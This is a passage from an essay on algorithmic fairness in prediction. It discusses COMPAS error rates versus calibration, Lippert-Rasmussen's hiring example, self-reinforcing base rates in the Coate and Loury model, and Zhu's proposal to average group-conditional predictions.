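In the entrance exam, the accurate rule admits 69% of the able As but only 19% of the able Bs, who have done nothing to deserve the lower chance. ProPublica made a similar complaint in 2016 about the risk-assessment tool COMPAS. It reported that, among defendants who did not reoffend, the tool had wrongly labelled 44.9% of Black defendants as higher-risk, compared with 23.5% of white defendants. The company that sells COMPAS replied that a given score meant the same risk for both races.

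In *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, Lippert-Rasmussen uses a hiring example to question the company's reply. Of 500 male applicants, 180 are qualified, but only 20 of 500 female applicants are, because past sexism kept women from getting experience. A hiring committee correctly judges 90% of the qualified applicants and 90% of the unqualified applicants of each sex.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
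| Qualified applicants the committee approves | 162 of 180 | 18 of 20 |
| Unqualified applicants it approves | 32 of 320 | 48 of 480 |
| Share of those approved who are qualified | 84% | 27% |

Researchers often test for bias by sending employers identical applications under male and female names. This committee would pass, because changing an applicant's sex would never change its decision. Yet its approval means much less for a woman than for a man. Lippert-Rasmussen argues that if this difference is not unfair in hiring, it is hard to see why it should be unfair in sentencing. So calibration is not always necessary for fairness, and there could in principle be a case for adjusting COMPAS until both races have the same false positive rate. Lippert-Rasmussen is confident that the two settings should be treated alike but less sure about this conclusion, and does not claim that courts should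 make the adjustment, since they must also prevent crime and keep the public's trust.

In this example, an employer who cares only about accuracy should reject every woman without looking at her application, because a woman the committee approves has only a 27% chance of being qualified. That raises the number of correct decisions from 900 to 930 out of 1,000, but it also rejects all 18 of the qualified women who would have been approved. Anyone who says that group differences are merely a consequence of information has to accept this uncomfortable result or explain why something else should outweigh accuracy here.

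The best reply is that error rates depend on who else is in the group. Suppose that 30 people whose coins always land tails join Hedden's room B. The predictor correctly predicts tails for all of them, and the room's false positive rate falls from 40% to 10%, though nobody who was already there gets a different prediction. Arresting many more harmless Black people and giving them low scores could lower COMPAS's false positive rate for Black defendants in the same way. A rate that can fall without any change in how a tool treats the people already in the group is a poor measure of how fairly it treats them.

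In a related argument that Lippert-Rasmussen discusses, the philosopher Robert Long argues that a Black defendant whom COMPAS wrongly labelled as dangerous has no reason to wish he had been white. COMPAS does not use race, so a white defendant with the same answers would have had the same score. Long concludes that unequal false positive rates give no one a complaint. Lippert-Rasmussen answers that the same reasoning defeats the demand for calibration, since an unqualified man in the hiring example would still have had a 10% chance of approval if he had been a woman.

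Long's argument works only for group-blind predictors. An applicant from group B who scores 60 in the entrance exam has a reason to wish they were in group A, because the college would then have admitted them with the same mark. So does every qualified woman whom the accuracy-only employer rejects. If a complaint depends on whether someone would have done better in another group, group-aware predictors, even when more accurate, are more open to complaint than group-blind ones.

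### Base rates with an unjust history

The women in Lippert-Rasmussen's example have less experience because earlier employers discriminated against them. An employer who uses their base rate disadvantages them again because of the same injustice. The records may also be wrong, since COMPAS learns from arrests rather than crimes, but the objection would apply even if every record were accurate.

Hedden replies that society should correct an injustice where it can do so best, which may not be in the predictor. For example, charging drivers to enter a city at busy times is hard on poor people. A government could exempt them, but then more of them would drive and traffic would get worse. It would do better to charge everyone and cut poor people's taxes. Similarly, a court could keep an accurate risk score and change the threshold for detention, or a government could spend more on schools and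 housing. Hedden accepts that such remedies may be politically impossible, and that it can then be right to change even a fair predictor, since a tax reform that never passes does not help someone denied a job today.

Diabetes screening shows that an unjust history does not by itself rule out using a base rate. If poverty and bad housing have given Black Americans more diabetes, a doctor who ignores the higher rate will find fewer of their cases and leave them worse off. The same history supports using group membership in screening but is a reason against using it in hiring, because what matters is whether the decision adds to the harm or helps to repair it. This makes the objection much more precise, but it also means nobody can settle it by looking at the predictor alone.

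### Decisions that create the base rates they rely on

A predictor can also be right about a difference that earlier decisions created, as in Kenneth Arrow's theory. The standard model comes from Coate and Loury's *Will Affirmative-Action Policies Eliminate Negative Stereotypes?* (1993), in which people become qualified only if the better chance of being accepted is worth the effort or expense.

To illustrate this with the entrance exam, suppose that a place is worth $10,000 to every applicant and that only those who prepare would succeed. The two groups are identical. In each, preparing costs $1,000 for 20% of applicants, $3,000 for 30% and $5,000 for 50%.

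| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Cut-off mark | 55 | 68.9 |
| Chance of admission without preparing | 31% | 3% |
| Chance of admission after preparing | 69% | 19% |
| What preparing is worth | $3,800 | $1,600 |
| Share who prepare | 50% | 20% |

The base rates in the last row are the same ones that led the college to choose these cut-offs. Its predictions will therefore be right every year, and more data will only confirm them, even though the groups differ only in how the college treats them.

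If the college had to use its best common mark of 61.2, preparing would raise anyone's chance of admission from 13% to 45%, an increase worth $3,200. Half of each group would then prepare. The next year, an accurate college would choose the same cut-off, 55, for both groups. If B is the disadvantaged group, the common mark would be temporary affirmative action in the narrow sense.

However, equal treatment can still lead to a bad result. If only a fifth of each group had prepared initially, the college would set the cut-off at 68.9 for everyone, and the share who prepare would stay at 20% in both groups.

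Coate and Loury were pessimistic about affirmative action. They showed that standards can stay unequal even under a rule that requires the same acceptance rate for every group. An employer may meet the requirement by lowering the standard for one group so far that its members are accepted without preparing, which leaves them little reason to prepare.

Zhu argues that machine learning makes a better remedy possible because a regulator can inspect a predictor but not an employer's thinking. Under Zhu's proposal, the predictor estimates each applicant's chance twice, once as if they were in group A and once as if they were in group B, then averages the two using the same weights for everyone. The college must rank applicants by this average. In Zhu's version of the Coate and Loury model, the only stable outcomes under this rule are those in which both groups face the same standard of evidence.

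Zhu's rule is better than hiding the group, because a predictor can often infer the group. In the earlier example with addresses, the cut-off was 66.4 marks in the district where most Bs live and 58.7 elsewhere. Preparing is then worth only $2,100 to people in the district, so most of them still won't do it. The base rates would settle at 47% for As and 32% for Bs. Under Zhu's rule the address makes no difference, because within a group it doesn't help predict an applicant's prospects, and everyone with the same mark gets the same score.

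Zhu defines fairness as equality on the raw scale, because equal raw-score cut-offs give both groups the same reason to prepare. This is the strongest argument against relying on accurate prediction alone, because it applies even when the predictions are accurate. But it holds only if people respond to the standard they face and the underlying differences between the groups are small enough for the gap to close, and both conditions have to be checked in each case. Zhu shows that the remedy still works to a significant extent when the training data are biased, or when one group's features look worse than those of equally qualified people in the other. If a gap comes from poor schooling that applicants cannot make up for by preparing, a common cut-off will keep admitting people with a lower predicted chance every year.

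In diabetes screening the argument is very weak, because nobody gains or loses weight to reach the cut-off for a blood test. In sentencing it could apply for a different reason. If time in prison makes people more likely to reoffend, a high score that leads to a longer sentence helps cause the crime it predicts, and the next version of the tool will be trained on that crime too.
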